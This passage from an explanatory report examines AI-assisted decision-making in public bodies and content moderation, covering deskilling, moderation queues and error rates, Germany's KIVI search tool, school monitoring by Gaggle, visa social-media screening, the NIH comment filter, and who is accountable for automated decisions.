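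The usual proposal for preserving such skills is regular work without the system. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in each shift, or practice on a simulator. Van de Sande and colleagues propose scheduled practice with the AI off and separate checks on performance with and without it. A benefits office could give its officers a random sample of late forms without a recommendation, and show recruits the system's recommendation only after they have decided. This would use up some of the time the software saves. Bainbridge thought that the most successful automated systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely have to step in. It is also uncertain whether the practice works. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both colonoscopy studies, told Scientific American that there is no established solution to deskilling yet.

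### What a convincing study would measure

The most important comparison is between people who lose a system after using it for a period and people who never had it. Wang and Baiocchi call the difference in their results the "skilling effect". If it is negative, the people who lost the system now do worse than those who never had it. Hypothetical results for a benefits office, all from week 40 of a study, show how the skilling effect differs from the gain from having the system.

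| Officer's experience up to week 40 | Recommendation shown in week 40? | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Never had the system | No | 80% |
| Never had the system | Yes, for the first time | 86% |
| Always had the system | Yes | 88% |
| Always had the system | No, just removed | 74% |

Permanent access raises accuracy by 8 points, from 80 to 88 per cent. The skilling effect is minus 6 points, the difference between 74 and 80. An agency that measured only the first figure would correctly conclude that the system helped, but would not learn that its staff had become worse at working alone. If it hid the recommendation in some of the regular users' cases, it would compare 88 per cent with 74 and overstate the gain as 14 points. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that colonoscopy trials contain this error.

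Wang and Baiocchi propose separating these effects by randomly assigning staff to have the system throughout, never have it, receive it at different dates or lose it at different dates. Few trials use anything close to this design. Of the 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance they reviewed, 51 dealt with changes in people's behaviour as they got used to the system.

A study in a benefits office would need some additions. The researchers should randomise recruits separately from experienced officers, since recruits may fail to learn a skill that experienced officers keep. Everyone should take the same test before the study and again several months later, without the system. The test should use files for which a tribunal or a panel of experienced officers has already settled the right answer, and some of those answers should depend on a fact for which the system has no field. Testing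 everyone again after a month of unaided work would show whether a lost skill returns, as the Norwegian results suggest it might. The researchers should also record how often officers consult one another, and whether those who stop doing so get worse at unusual cases.

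## How does AI content moderation work, and what does it leave to human moderators?

Content moderators help train the software that takes over their work, because it learns from the labels they give to posts. Moderators for companies such as TikTok and Meta check posts against the platform's rules. They work for private firms or those firms' contractors and enforce mostly private rules, so they are not street-level bureaucrats. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), 99 per cent of platforms' moderation decisions in the EU in the first half of 2025 enforced the platforms' own terms and conditions. Public bodies have adopted the same methods to screen what people write and post.

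### From upload to label

Suppose an armed group releases a photograph of its fighters, and a woman posts it with the caption "These men burned down my uncle's shop". The platform bans support for the group but allows people to condemn it or report on it.

The software first compares the photograph with a bank of images that the platform has already judged. Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* dates this search for duplicates to 2007 for copyright infringement and 2009 for images of child sexual abuse. If an employee has put the photograph in the bank, the platform can remove the woman's post without anybody reading her caption. This works well for images of child abuse, which no caption could excuse, but a political image can mean different things in different posts.

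The Oversight Board, a semi-independent body that Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, reviewed a case from Colombia. The Verge Today's *Meta facebook oversight board decisions automated image takedowns extremist groups* reports that Meta's image bank contained a cartoon of Colombian police officers beating a man with batons, so the system flagged the cartoon for removal when users posted it. The Board counted 215 appeals, 98 per cent of them successful, but Meta left the cartoon in the bank until the Board took up the case. Under Robodebt, too, a successful appeal corrected one person's debt but left the rule unchanged.

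If the photograph matches nothing in the bank, a classifier gives the post a score for each kind of violation, such as 0.83 for supporting terrorism. Policy staff have already chosen these categories, and engineers have chosen the labelled examples the classifier was trained on.

Managers have also set the thresholds. If posts scoring above 0.95 come down automatically and those between 0.60 and 0.95 go to a person, the woman's post joins the review queue. The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* (2024) describes how platforms now enforce their rules by sorting posts into those that stay up, come down or go to human review.

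A moderator then opens the post and picks a label from a list, such as "support", "condemnation" or "news reporting". She decides what the caption means, but has no say in which posts reach her, which labels are on the list or what penalty each label carries.

If the moderator picks the wrong label, the woman can appeal. EU law bars platforms from deciding appeals with software alone, so a person must help decide whether the label was right, but the appeal can't challenge the rule itself.

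Engineers use the moderators' labels and the results of appeals to retrain the classifier, so one label can affect posts that the moderator never sees. The engineers also decide what to do when moderators disagree. If three out of five called a post satire, a majority vote would record it as satire and discard the disagreement, although the split might have been a good reason to send similar posts to a person. Posts that scored below 0.60 produce no labels unless users report them or the platform checks a random sample. Without such reports or checks, the classifier can keep missing the same kind of violation.

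### A million posts

A hypothetical batch of 1,000,000 posts shows how this sorting affects the moderators' queue. Of these posts, 5,000 break the rules. The classifier catches 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the posts that follow the rules.

| | Break the rules | Break no rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4,500 | 19,900 | 24,400 |
| Not flagged | 500 | 975,100 | 975,600 |
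| Total | 5,000 | 995,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 4,500 of the 24,400 flagged posts break a rule, so the classifier's precision is about 18 per cent. Precision is low because harmless posts outnumber violations by 199 to 1, even though the classifier wrongly flags only a small share of them. At 30 seconds per post, moderators need about 203 hours to review the queue, and they spend more than four-fifths of that time on posts that should stay up. They never see the 500 violations that the classifier missed, so however good their judgement is, they can correct only its false positives.

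Accuracy, the share of all posts a system gets right, hides these problems. This classifier is about 98 per cent accurate, but a program that never flagged anything would be 99.5 per cent accurate, because so few posts break the rules.

Now suppose the platform automatically removes the 3,100 posts with the highest scores, and 3,000 of them do break the rules. The precision of these removals is 97 per cent, but a hundred harmless posts disappear without anyone looking at them. Moderators get the other 21,300 flagged posts, of which only 7 per cent break a rule. If the moderators judge every post correctly, software makes 67 per cent of all removals, although people have decided 87 per cent of the flagged cases.

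Companies tend to publish the share of removals made by AI. AEI's *The Use of AI in Online Content Moderation* quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, telling the US Congress in March 2021 that AI took down more than 95 per cent of the hate speech the company removed. Such figures exclude posts that moderators checked and left up.

### Why identical posts can need different labels

A moderator who reads the woman's caption can see that she is condemning the gunmen. A classifier may be less able to tell, because the same photograph and many of the same words appear in posts that support them. Quartz's *Meta's Oversight Board says AI alone isn't enough* reports that during the Israel-Hamas war, Meta's filter was poor at distinguishing posts that discussed or condemned Hamas from posts that supported it. A human rights report on the 2021 conflict had already found that Meta over-enforced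 its rules more on Arabic content. Activists who feared the filter began writing "P\*les+in1ans" to get past it.

The words of a post don't always show whether it is abusive. If a hundred posts consist of the same sentence containing a slur, seventy might be abuse and thirty might come from members of the group it insults, who have reclaimed it among themselves. A system that processes only the text has to give every post the same score, so it makes thirty mistakes if it removes them all and seventy if it leaves them up. More training examples would not help. Similar problems arise with satire, which repeats the view it mocks, and with news reports that quote threats.

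With dialect, the labels themselves can be wrong. A word may be an insult in one city and a friendly greeting in another. If all the labellers come from the first city, the classifier learns to treat the word as an insult wherever it appears, and more labels from the same people would only reinforce this.

Former TikTok moderators have described cruder mistakes, according to *Moderarea postărilor pe TikTok se schimbă radical* (Moise, 2026). They said the software mistook fingers in the shape of a gun for a real gun and stains on a wall for blood, and struggled with comments in which users combined emoji into a code. Former moderators have some reason to dwell on the software's failures, but a platform or regulator could test these claims because they are specific.

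Human reviewers can miss context too. Meta (2026) describes someone who logs in from a new location, changes the password and edits the profile. Each step looks harmless to a human reviewer, but the company says its AI recognised the combination as an account takeover. A moderator who sees only a photograph and a caption, without the surrounding conversation, also lacks much the same context as the classifier.

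### Judging posts or supplying labels

A moderator who spends 30 seconds on each post decides on 120 posts an hour, or 960 in an eight-hour shift. In 30 seconds she can read a caption, but probably not the conversation it belongs to. She has little discretion in Davis's sense, even if her guidelines tell her to consider context.

An accuracy score can further reduce a moderator's room for judgement. Suppose an auditor relabels a sample of the posts she reviewed, and her employer expects 95% of their labels to match. If she thinks a post is satire but expects the auditor to read it literally, she can protect her score by labelling it as literal. She is then predicting the auditor's label instead of judging the post. A benefits officer who confirms an automated recommendation she doubts is in a similar position.

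Employers have good reasons for setting such targets. Two users who post the same joke in the same setting should get the same decision, and inconsistent labels make poor training data. But a label records the moderator's conclusion without her reasons. If she has nowhere to write that a post was quoting someone, the user can't dispute that reason and engineers can't use it in retraining. A comment box and a few extra minutes on doubtful posts would preserve more of her judgement, though the platform would have to pay for the time.

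### What the platforms report

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to give users a statement of reasons for each moderation decision and send the statements to a public database. In early September 2026, the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* listed 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms over the previous 180 days, and classed 43 per cent of the decisions as fully automated. That percentage is a poor guide to how platforms moderate speech. A few marketplaces dominate the total, according to Kieran Maynard's *DSA Transparency Database*, a site that regroups the official data. Google Shopping alone removes hundreds of millions of product listings a month.

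*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examines 630 million statements that eight large social media platforms submitted for the second half of 2025. TikTok classed 91 per cent of its decisions as fully automated. X classed almost none that way, although it acted on posts nearly instantly. Facebook and Instagram classed none as fully automated, but described extensive automated moderation in their separate transparency reports. The differences seem to depend partly on how each company reports its decisions.

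The platforms also reported how well their automated systems performed. Recall is the share of rule-breaking items a system catches. It was 90 per cent in the invented batch.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube (user content) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

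Facebook reported perfect accuracy, presumably after rounding, even though its systems missed almost half of the violations. This is possible because violations are rare. YouTube's figure would mean that its systems missed more than 99 per cent of violations. That is hard to believe, and YouTube may have calculated the figure in an unusual way.

TikTok's recall figure may also leave out some violations. According to Social Media Today, TikTok said that its automated systems dealt with 93.8 per cent of all violating content without human review in the same six months, the same figure it gave for recall. If TikTok used one number for both, its recall excludes violations that neither software nor people found. In the invented batch, that would mean leaving out any of the 500 missed posts that nobody reported.

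Even a precise automated system makes many mistakes when it removes millions of uploads. In the first half of 2026, TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU, 94.1 per cent of them without human review (Drecksler, 2026, *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU*). If the earlier precision of 97.6 per cent still held, about 2.3 million of the automated removals were wrong.

Appeals provide a check on moderation decisions that does not rely on a platform's own test. Since the Digital Services Act took effect, users have appealed against 165 million decisions through platforms' internal systems, and 30 per cent of those decisions have been reversed, according to the European Commission. In the first half of 2025, out-of-court bodies handled more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52 per cent of the cases they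 closed. These figures cannot be treated as error rates for the software, because people mostly appeal when they think a decision is wrong, and human moderators made some of the original decisions.

Outside reviewers cannot always judge a case. According to the *Transparency Report* (2026) of the Appeals Centre, an out-of-court dispute body, platforms were unable or unwilling to provide the content needed for an independent review in the vast majority of disputes about suspended accounts. When platforms had removed posts for breaking their rules on restricted goods and services, the Appeals Centre disagreed with them about 65 per cent of the time.

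### Written rules and language models

An older classifier usually needs new labelled examples when a rule changes. A large language model can instead take the written rule and the post as input and classify whether the post breaks the rule. Policy staff could add an exception for people who condemn an armed group, and the model could apply it the same day. The staff who write the rule would then be in much the same position as the system designers at the Dutch student grants office. The model can also generate an explanation for its label, but the explanation may not describe how it reached that label.

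Meta's models still learn from human moderators. By June 2026, language models had replaced about half of the company's requests for human moderation, and Meta planned to exceed 90 per cent for some kinds of content by the end of the year, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, citing the Financial Times. heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* reports that the training material included reviewers' past decisions on appeals. Those decisions will become dated as slang changes and new conflicts begin, so people will have to judge new cases before a model can learn from them.

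Meta says that its language models make 13 per cent fewer errors than people and catch 10 per cent more violations. Employees told the Financial Times that the models still remove or hide harmless posts and that Meta was introducing them with too little oversight. Both accounts could be true, since 13 per cent fewer errors would leave 87 mistakes where people had made 100. Counting errors also requires a set of decisions treated as correct. If Meta's staff made those decisions, the test measures agreement with Meta's own reading of its rules, which makes it a weak test of how well the models judge satire or reclaimed slurs.

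### What automation does better

At 30 seconds per post, moderators would need about 8,300 hours to review the whole invented batch without a classifier, compared with 203 hours for only the flagged posts. Real platforms handle far more posts. According to *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026), TikTok removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, over 97 per cent of them with automated detection. Reviewing each of those videos for 30 seconds would take about 3,000 people working full time for the quarter.

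Software can also act before many people have seen a post. Moise notes that, according to TikTok, 99 per cent of the material its AI removed between January and April 2026 was taken down before any user reported it. Even a moderator who understood every nuance would do little good by removing a video of a killing after a million people had watched it.

Automation may also spare moderators some of the worst material. Lynda Ouazar, who moderated for TikTok for three years, told Elton that the work involved "pornography, and lots of it", as well as terrorism, rape, self-harm and the sexual exploitation of children. Meta says it wants software to take over tasks such as repetitive reviews of graphic content.

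Meta also says that its newer systems work in the languages of 98 per cent of people online, and that it previously covered about 80 languages. Without these systems, users whose language no moderator reads may get no competent review at all. The company says that in early tests the systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams and reduced mistakes by more than 60 per cent. It also says they stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no team had caught before. If independent tests confirmed these results, they would be a strong reason to automate this kind of work, because the right answer depends less on irony or a speaker's identity.

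The Oversight Board's co-chairs accept much of this case. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues welcome the prospect of fewer false positives and better moderation in neglected languages. But they say AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language, and they worry about language models in effect deciding which speech stays online. They ask Meta to publish its test results, including how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones, and to run regular audits. They want independent oversight whether people or software do the moderating.

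### The jobs that remain

By May 2025, Meta had said publicly that it was relying more on AI to enforce its rules, according to WYSU (2025). In March 2026, it announced that it would use fewer outside contractors for moderation. Accenture is one of the companies that have supplied moderators, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Meta said it would deploy the new AI systems once they consistently outperformed its current methods, and that people would still play a key role in the highest-risk decisions, such as appeals from users who have lost their accounts.

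TikTok has cut its own staff. In 2025, it put more than 400 jobs in London at risk. The TUC's *Unions and online safety campaigners call on MPs to stop TikTok* describes a letter to MPs in which British unions and online safety campaigners protested. TikTok told a parliamentary committee that the cuts would improve the "efficacy of moderation" but did not share its data or risk assessment, according to MLex's *UK committee accuses TikTok of secrecy about AI use in content moderation* (2025). Nation.Cymru's *TikTok fails to ease MPs’ concerns over AI moderation* (2025) reports that the committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, called it "deeply concerning" that the company could not show that users would be no worse off.

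Further cuts followed in 2026, when TikTok planned to remove about 300 jobs in Ireland while promising hundreds of new specialist ones in Dublin. The Straits Times' *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year* (2026) reports that the same round reached Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia. In August, TikTok announced 250 job cuts in the United States and the closure of its Nashville office, according to Begeek's *TikTok réduit ses équipes de modération aux États-Unis* (2026). In the EU, it had 3,738 human moderators in the first half of 2026, down from 6,354 in October 2024, although Drecksler notes that this was 64 more than in the previous half-year.

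The software made these cuts possible, but the companies chose to make them. In the hypothetical batch, removing 3,100 posts automatically saves about 26 hours of review. A manager could cut that many staff hours, or give moderators 34 seconds for each remaining post instead of 30.

Taking away the easy cases could even make a moderator's work more professional, as the "enablement" side of the debate about officials would predict. She would spend her day on satire, disputed reporting and appeals, where her judgement is most useful. She would need time to read the whole conversation, somewhere to record her reasons and a way to remove a wrongly banned cartoon from the bank. Meta did not say in its announcement how many reviewers will remain or how long they will have for each appeal.

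## What happens when public bodies use AI to screen what people write and post?

A regulator that searches the web for hate speech and a school that scans pupils' essays for signs of self-harm have much the same task as a platform's moderators. Platforms usually penalise users by removing a post or closing an account, but a public body can order a website to be blocked, send a police officer or cancel a visa. Much therefore depends on whether a person reads the flagged text and who that person is.

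### A German search for illegal content

Germany's 14 state media authorities, which regulate private broadcasting and online media, use a search tool called KIVI to look for hate speech, depictions of violence, pornography and other content harmful to minors. The authority in North Rhine-Westphalia commissioned KIVI from Condat, a Berlin company, and has used AI in this work since 2020. KIVI monitors more than 10,000 public social media profiles and websites a day, according to the authority's *How We Use Artificial Intelligence to Combat Hate Speech*.

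The search starts from keywords and links. Landesregierung Schleswig-Holstein's *Vorbereitung eines Neunten Staatsvertrags zur Änderung medienrechtlicher Staatsverträge* (2026), a letter from the state government to its parliament, explains that KIVI copies content from public pages and, when a page looks suspicious, also searches the pages it links to. Whoever chooses the keywords therefore strongly influences what staff see. Staff may never see an offence written in unfamiliar slang on a page that no suspicious page links to.

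Suppose KIVI flags a photograph of a swastika on a public profile. German law bans displaying the symbol but makes exceptions for uses such as teaching and reporting on history. An employee first sees the category of the suspected violation, and the image may be blurred to protect her. She then opens it and decides whether the suspicion is justified. If the profile belongs to a history museum, she rejects the flag, and the case goes back to the tool to improve its later flagging. If she confirms the suspicion, she records this and passes the case to the legal team. The authority acts against whoever posted the image only after these steps.

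The employee is in a stronger position than the call workers in Allegheny County, who needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss certain high-risk calls. Here, confirming a flag makes more work for the authority than rejecting it. But she sees the label "hate speech" before she sees the picture, and the label could influence how she interprets it. The authority does not give the share of flags that staff reject or the time they have for each one, so outsiders can't tell how carefully staff review the flags.

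So far, the authorities have relied on their general powers to supervise online media under a treaty on protecting minors. The Rundfunkkommission der Länder (2025), the states' joint broadcasting commission, proposed a specific legal basis because KIVI operates in an area sensitive for fundamental rights. The proposal became draft § 109a of the Interstate Media Treaty, an agreement among the German states. *Ninth State Treaty amending state treaties on media law* (2025) contains the December 2025 version, with notes on each paragraph.

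Under the draft, a person must check each possible violation without delay. If the reviewer can't confirm it, the authority must delete the personal data immediately. The authority must also delete the data within 30 days if nobody has checked the flag. This deadline matters most when the authority is short of staff. A flag that nobody examines under § 109a lapses, whereas under Robodebt a case that no officer examined could become a debt. But the draft does not stop KIVI from finding the same post again.

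The draft also bans searches for a particular person's data and requires authorities to validate the tool before they use it and regularly afterwards. Authorities may anonymise or pseudonymise data from rejected cases for training before deleting the originals. An authority that takes action against a provider (whoever is responsible for the content) must disclose that it used the tool, but it does not have to tell people whose posts its staff looked at and cleared.

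Every year, the authorities would have to publish the "key results" of using the tool, but the draft does not define that term. If the reports leave out how many flags staff reject, readers will see how much KIVI flags but not how often it is wrong.

The draft is not yet law. The heads of the state governments agreed on a text on 25 June 2026 and plan to sign it by January 2027, according to Senat von Berlin's *Neunter Staatsvertrag zur Änderung medienrechtlicher Staatsverträge* (2026). The text keeps the human check, the 30-day limit and the annual report. According to Landesregierung Schleswig-Holstein, it should take effect on 1 August 2027. The regulator in North Rhine-Westphalia has approved a contract to develop KIVI further, according to Landesanstalt für Medien NRW's *Beschluss der 42. Sitzung der Medienkommission* (2026).

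The June text would also let an authority decline to act on a violation if there is little public interest in doing so. Officials will probably need this explicit discretion, because a tool that searches 10,000 pages a day could find more violations than the lawyers can pursue.

### Monitoring pupils' accounts in the United States

KIVI searches what people have published, but American schools also scan private messages and unfinished homework. O'Daffer and Bloss (2025), in *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth*, examined the websites of 14 companies that monitor pupils for schools. Twelve reported monitoring pupils around the clock, in and out of school. Ten reported using AI to flag pupils' activity, but only six reported having a team of people to check the flags. Two said their own staff respond to crises, which can include contacting the police at their discretion. Someone who has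 never met the pupil may then make a decision that would otherwise fall to a counsellor or head teacher.

The most useful error figures come from Lawrence, Kansas, where the school district bought a monitoring service called Gaggle in 2023. It scans the contents of pupils' school Google accounts for signs of danger such as self-harm, drug use and violence. Gaggle's contractors review flagged items first, according to allegations described in *Victory court notes journalism advisers legal protections* (2025), an article in The Budget, Lawrence High School's student newspaper. School officials then decide what to do.

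*Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025), an Associated Press report, analysed records of more than 1,200 incidents that Gaggle reported to the district over ten months. Officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including over 200 false alarms caused by homework. If Gaggle's contractors had already discarded some flags, the share of non-issues among the software's own flags was even higher. The records don't show how many pupils in trouble the software missed.

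Officials did not defer to the software in these cases, since they dismissed nearly 800 alerts. But they could not always undo its actions. Gaggle flagged images from a photography class as nudity and automatically removed them from the students' accounts. The principal's office called the students in, and some of them proved the mistake with copies on their own devices. Without those copies, the staff would have had no picture to judge. The district later adjusted the settings to reduce false alerts.

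Officials in Lawrence also say that the software has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. Pupils' privacy makes this hard to check. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, cites an Associated Press finding that no independent research has confirmed the companies' claims to save lives. But if even a few of the threats were real, a counsellor who reached one of those pupils in time might well think hundreds of false alarms were justified.

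In Polk County, Florida, school safety officers reported nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years. Of these, 72, or about one in seven, led to involuntary hospitalisation under a state law on mental health crises. Some of these interventions may have saved lives, but Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, told Lurye that many children remember involuntary examinations as traumatic. The totals don't show whether a counsellor spoke to the child first or could have chosen a milder response.

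Police in Tennessee arrested a 13-year-old girl in August 2023 over a message in a school chat. Her friends had teased her about her tan and called her Mexican, and she replied with a joke about killing Mexicans on Thursday. Her mother says officers interrogated and strip-searched her and that she spent the night in a cell. The mother blames software that flags words regardless of context.

But much of the harm came from how adults responded to the sentence the software found, and from the law that shaped their response. People could have read the whole conversation before anyone arrested her. A state law passed that year requires schools to report any threat of mass violence against a school to the police immediately, which gives staff a strong reason to report even a message they think is a joke. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said the school had not used the product as intended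 and that he wished it had treated the message as a "teachable moment".

Monitoring may also keep teachers from using their judgement at all. The pupils who sued the Lawrence district claim that Gaggle intercepts messages asking teachers and other trusted adults for help, according to The Lawrence Times' *Lawrence schools no longer using Gaggle*. If they are right, a teacher who knows a pupil well might never receive that pupil's request for help.

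In 2025 the district replaced Gaggle with a similar product, ManagedMethods, which it said would save about $35,000 a year. The Lawrence Times found from the companies' websites that Gaggle employs people to help evaluate pupils' material, while ManagedMethods appears to use only AI. The district may have given up one stage of human review to save money. It did not announce the change, and the school board did not vote on it.

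### The Lawrence lawsuit

Nine current and former pupils sued the district in August 2025. They argue that the monitoring violates their constitutional rights to free speech and protection from unreasonable searches. The district says it monitors accounts to keep pupils safe and comply with federal laws such as the Children's Internet Protection Act, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Federal judge finds Lawrence school district violated open records law*.

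In April 2026, Judge Kathryn Vratil allowed the constitutional claims against the district to continue. She removed the school board and two administrators from the case, and dismissed graduated pupils' requests for an order to stop the monitoring. The Lawrence Times reports in *Lawrence school district must answer record requests from plaintiffs* that she also rejected the district's argument that dropping Gaggle had settled the matter, because the district had only changed suppliers.

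The pupils have had trouble even learning how the monitoring works. In October 2025, two student journalists asked the district for contracts, policies and records of how it had configured the software. The Budget (2026) reports that the district took three months to reply substantively, and then quoted them $12,815 to process the requests. Vratil ruled in April that this had broken the state's open records law. In June she found that the district had not acted in good faith, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Federal judge orders Lawrence school district to pay attorney fees to students*.

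Schneider (2026) reports in *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit* that the district must pay more than $113,000 of the students' legal fees. The district had agreed to exempt student journalists' files from monitoring, but the plaintiffs say it never did. A jury trial is due in January 2027, so no court has yet decided whether the monitoring is constitutional.

The Knight First Amendment Institute sued a Texas school district that refused to reveal which keywords and websites it monitors or blocks. The district argued that disclosure would expose its network to security threats, and the trial court ruled for the district in March 2026, according to the institute. Parents there can't find out whether the list covers only threats and self-harm or also, say, discussion of sexuality.

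### Screening visa holders' social media

There is much less evidence about the US government's screening of foreigners' social media, and some sources on AI's role in it are much stronger than others. Axios' *State Dept. to use AI to revoke visas of foreign students* quotes unnamed senior State Department officials on "Catch and Revoke", an initiative launched in March 2025 to cancel the visas of foreigners who appear to support Hamas or other designated terrorist groups. The officials described AI-assisted reviews of tens of thousands of student visa holders' accounts, and one said a post that looked "pro-Hamas" could be grounds for cancelling a visa.

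These statements show that officials intended to use AI, but not whether it would search for posts, score them or summarise them for an officer. Axios reports that a consular official usually decides whether to revoke a visa after an alert about an arrest or a suspension from school, but doesn't make clear whether the same official decides when the alert is about a post. This matters because support for Hamas, unlike an arrest, has to be inferred from someone's words, which Meta's filter did poorly.

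Three unions that represent graduate student workers sued the State Department in October 2025 (*UAW v. Department of State*). According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's summary of the complaint, they allege that the government uses AI and other automated tools to watch the online speech of every visa holder and noncitizen in the country. They also allege that a "Tiger Team" of analysts at the Department of Homeland Security compiled factual records about people whose speech the government disliked.

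The complaint contains the plaintiffs' allegations, not a court's findings, and the project lists the case as still in litigation. If the allegation about the Tiger Team is right, people assembled the evidence against each speaker. It would still be unclear whether software chose the speakers, or whether an analyst who thought a post was harmless could close the file.

The US State Department extended its social media vetting to religious workers and fiancé(e)s of US citizens, among others, from 30 March 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *State Department Expands Social Media Vetting for Visa Seekers* (2026). Earlier checks on applicants for H-1B visas, which are for skilled workers, focused on people who had worked in fields such as fact-checking and content moderation. This vetting need not involve AI, since consular officers can read profiles themselves. The Immigration Policy Tracking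 Project has collected other reports on related activities, such as the immigration enforcement agency paying contractors to identify accounts it considered threatening.

The more profiles each officer has to check, the more tempting it will be to rely on software to select the posts. The officials' statements and the summary of the complaint don't include an error rate or how often officers reject what the software finds. On this evidence, the government has told the public too little to establish whether AI has replaced consular officers' judgement.

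### A word filter on an agency's own pages

Public agencies also moderate comments on their own social media pages, sometimes with filters much simpler than a classifier. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, set its Facebook and Instagram pages to hide comments containing certain words, including "cruel" and "torture". It treated comments about animal testing as off-topic. The animal rights group PETA and two commenters sued, and a federal appeals court in Washington ruled for them in *PETA v. Tabak* (2024).

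The court held that the restriction was unreasonable and violated the First Amendment. A significant share of the agency's own posts were about animal research, so comments about animal testing could hardly be off-topic on all of them. The filter applied the same list to every post, regardless of topic. The list also disadvantaged opponents of animal experiments, who are more likely than supporters to write "torture". An earlier version had included PETA's name.

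NIH staff used their judgement to choose which words to block, but no one judged each comment as it arrived. An employee who saw "this cruel disease killed my father" under a post about cancer would have had no reason to hide it, but a filter set to catch "cruel" would hide it anyway. A language model could probably avoid that mistake. The other problem was that the agency had defined an entire subject as off-topic, and a better filter would only have enforced that definition more thoroughly.

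### What protected the reviewers' judgement

| | KIVI | Monitoring in Lawrence | Visa screening | NIH filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the system scans | Public profiles and websites | Pupils' school accounts | Social media of visa holders; AI's role in vetting applicants is unclear | Comments on the agency's pages |
| Who reviews a flag | Authority staff, then lawyers | Contractors under Gaggle, then school officials | Apparently analysts and consular officers | Nobody before the comment is hidden |
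| What staff can change | They can reject a flag before the authority acts | They can dismiss an alert, but may be too late to stop a deletion | Unclear | They can change the list of words |
| Error figures | None found | Almost two-thirds of alerts were non-issues | None found | None found |
| Who can challenge the result | The provider, if the authority acts | Pupils, in court | Unions are challenging the programme in court | Commenters, in court |

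The clearest evidence that staff kept using their own judgement comes from Lawrence, where officials dismissed most of Gaggle's alerts. They could open a flagged essay and see that it was homework, much as the Allegheny call workers could check the county's records. KIVI's reviewers can also look at the flagged content, and their authority acts only after they confirm a violation. Their judgement is probably safe too, but this inference is based only on the procedure, since there is no rejection rate to show how often reviewers dismiss flags.

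Whether staff see material before or after the software acts seems to matter more than how advanced the software is. Gaggle's AI deleted photographs before school staff had seen them, and NIH's simple list hid comments before anyone had read them. In both cases, staff could at best correct what the software had already done. Tennessee's reporting law had a similar effect without any software, because it pushed schools to call the police before staff had worked out what a pupil meant.

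Some of these protections are more likely to last than others. The Lawrence district may have lost Gaggle's human reviewers when it looked for a cheaper contract. The German authorities already have people check KIVI's flags, but § 109a would make this a legal duty, which a regulator could not drop to save money.

Outsiders can assess the Lawrence officials' judgement only because the officials recorded which alerts were non-issues and a public records request revealed the data. A media authority or a consulate could keep the same kind of record with little effort by noting each flag its staff reject and why.

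## Who answers for a decision that a system has made?

Under Mark Bovens's definition, an official is accountable for a decision only if she has to explain it to someone who can question her, pass judgement and impose consequences. Each of these conditions can fail when software stops a claimant's payments because of a late renewal form.

When the claimant calls to ask why, the officer may see only a risk score and the words "payment stopped". The officer can repeat the result but doesn't know which facts produced it, so she can't say whether the claimant's hospital stay counted. An engineer at the supplier might be able to find out, but the claimant has no way to reach him.

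The claimant may also be questioning someone who has no power over the decision. A tribunal can ask the officer to defend a decision she did not make, while the analyst who chose the threshold two years earlier never appears. Even if the tribunal restores the claimant's payments, the rule stays in place for everyone else, as it did under Robodebt.

The consequences may then fall on the wrong person or on nobody. The agency might reprimand the officer for confirming a recommendation she had four minutes to check, or apologise for a "system error" and discipline no one. Meanwhile, the claimant may have missed a rent payment.

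### Where the blame goes

In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in societies that rely on computers. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, applies them to machine learning.

The best-known barrier is "many hands", the difficulty of saying who is at fault when many people contributed to a harm. *The Problem of Many Hands* cites a 1980 article by Dennis Thompson that applied the idea to public officials, before it was used in computing. In the benefits office, a lawyer may have defined "good cause", a contractor prepared the old records, a manager set the threshold and an officer confirmed the result. Cooper and colleagues add that developers now often build on models that other companies trained for general use. Some of the people who contributed to a decision may therefore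 never have heard of the agency.

Another barrier is blaming the computer, which Nissenbaum compared to blaming a bullet for a shooting. The bullet causes the wound but has no intent, and people who accept it as the explanation may stop looking for the shooter. The remaining barriers are the habit of treating "bugs" as unavoidable and software companies' freedom to own a product without accepting liability for it.

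Machine learning makes the excuse about bugs more persuasive. A supplier that promises a model that is right 94 per cent of the time can dismiss any particular mistake as one of the six expected in every hundred decisions. This is partly fair, since no classifier is perfect. But somebody decided that 94 per cent was good enough for stopping people's payments, and that person can be asked to justify the decision.

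*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes cases in which the wrong person takes the blame. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator protects the technological system by absorbing the blame for a failure they had little control over.

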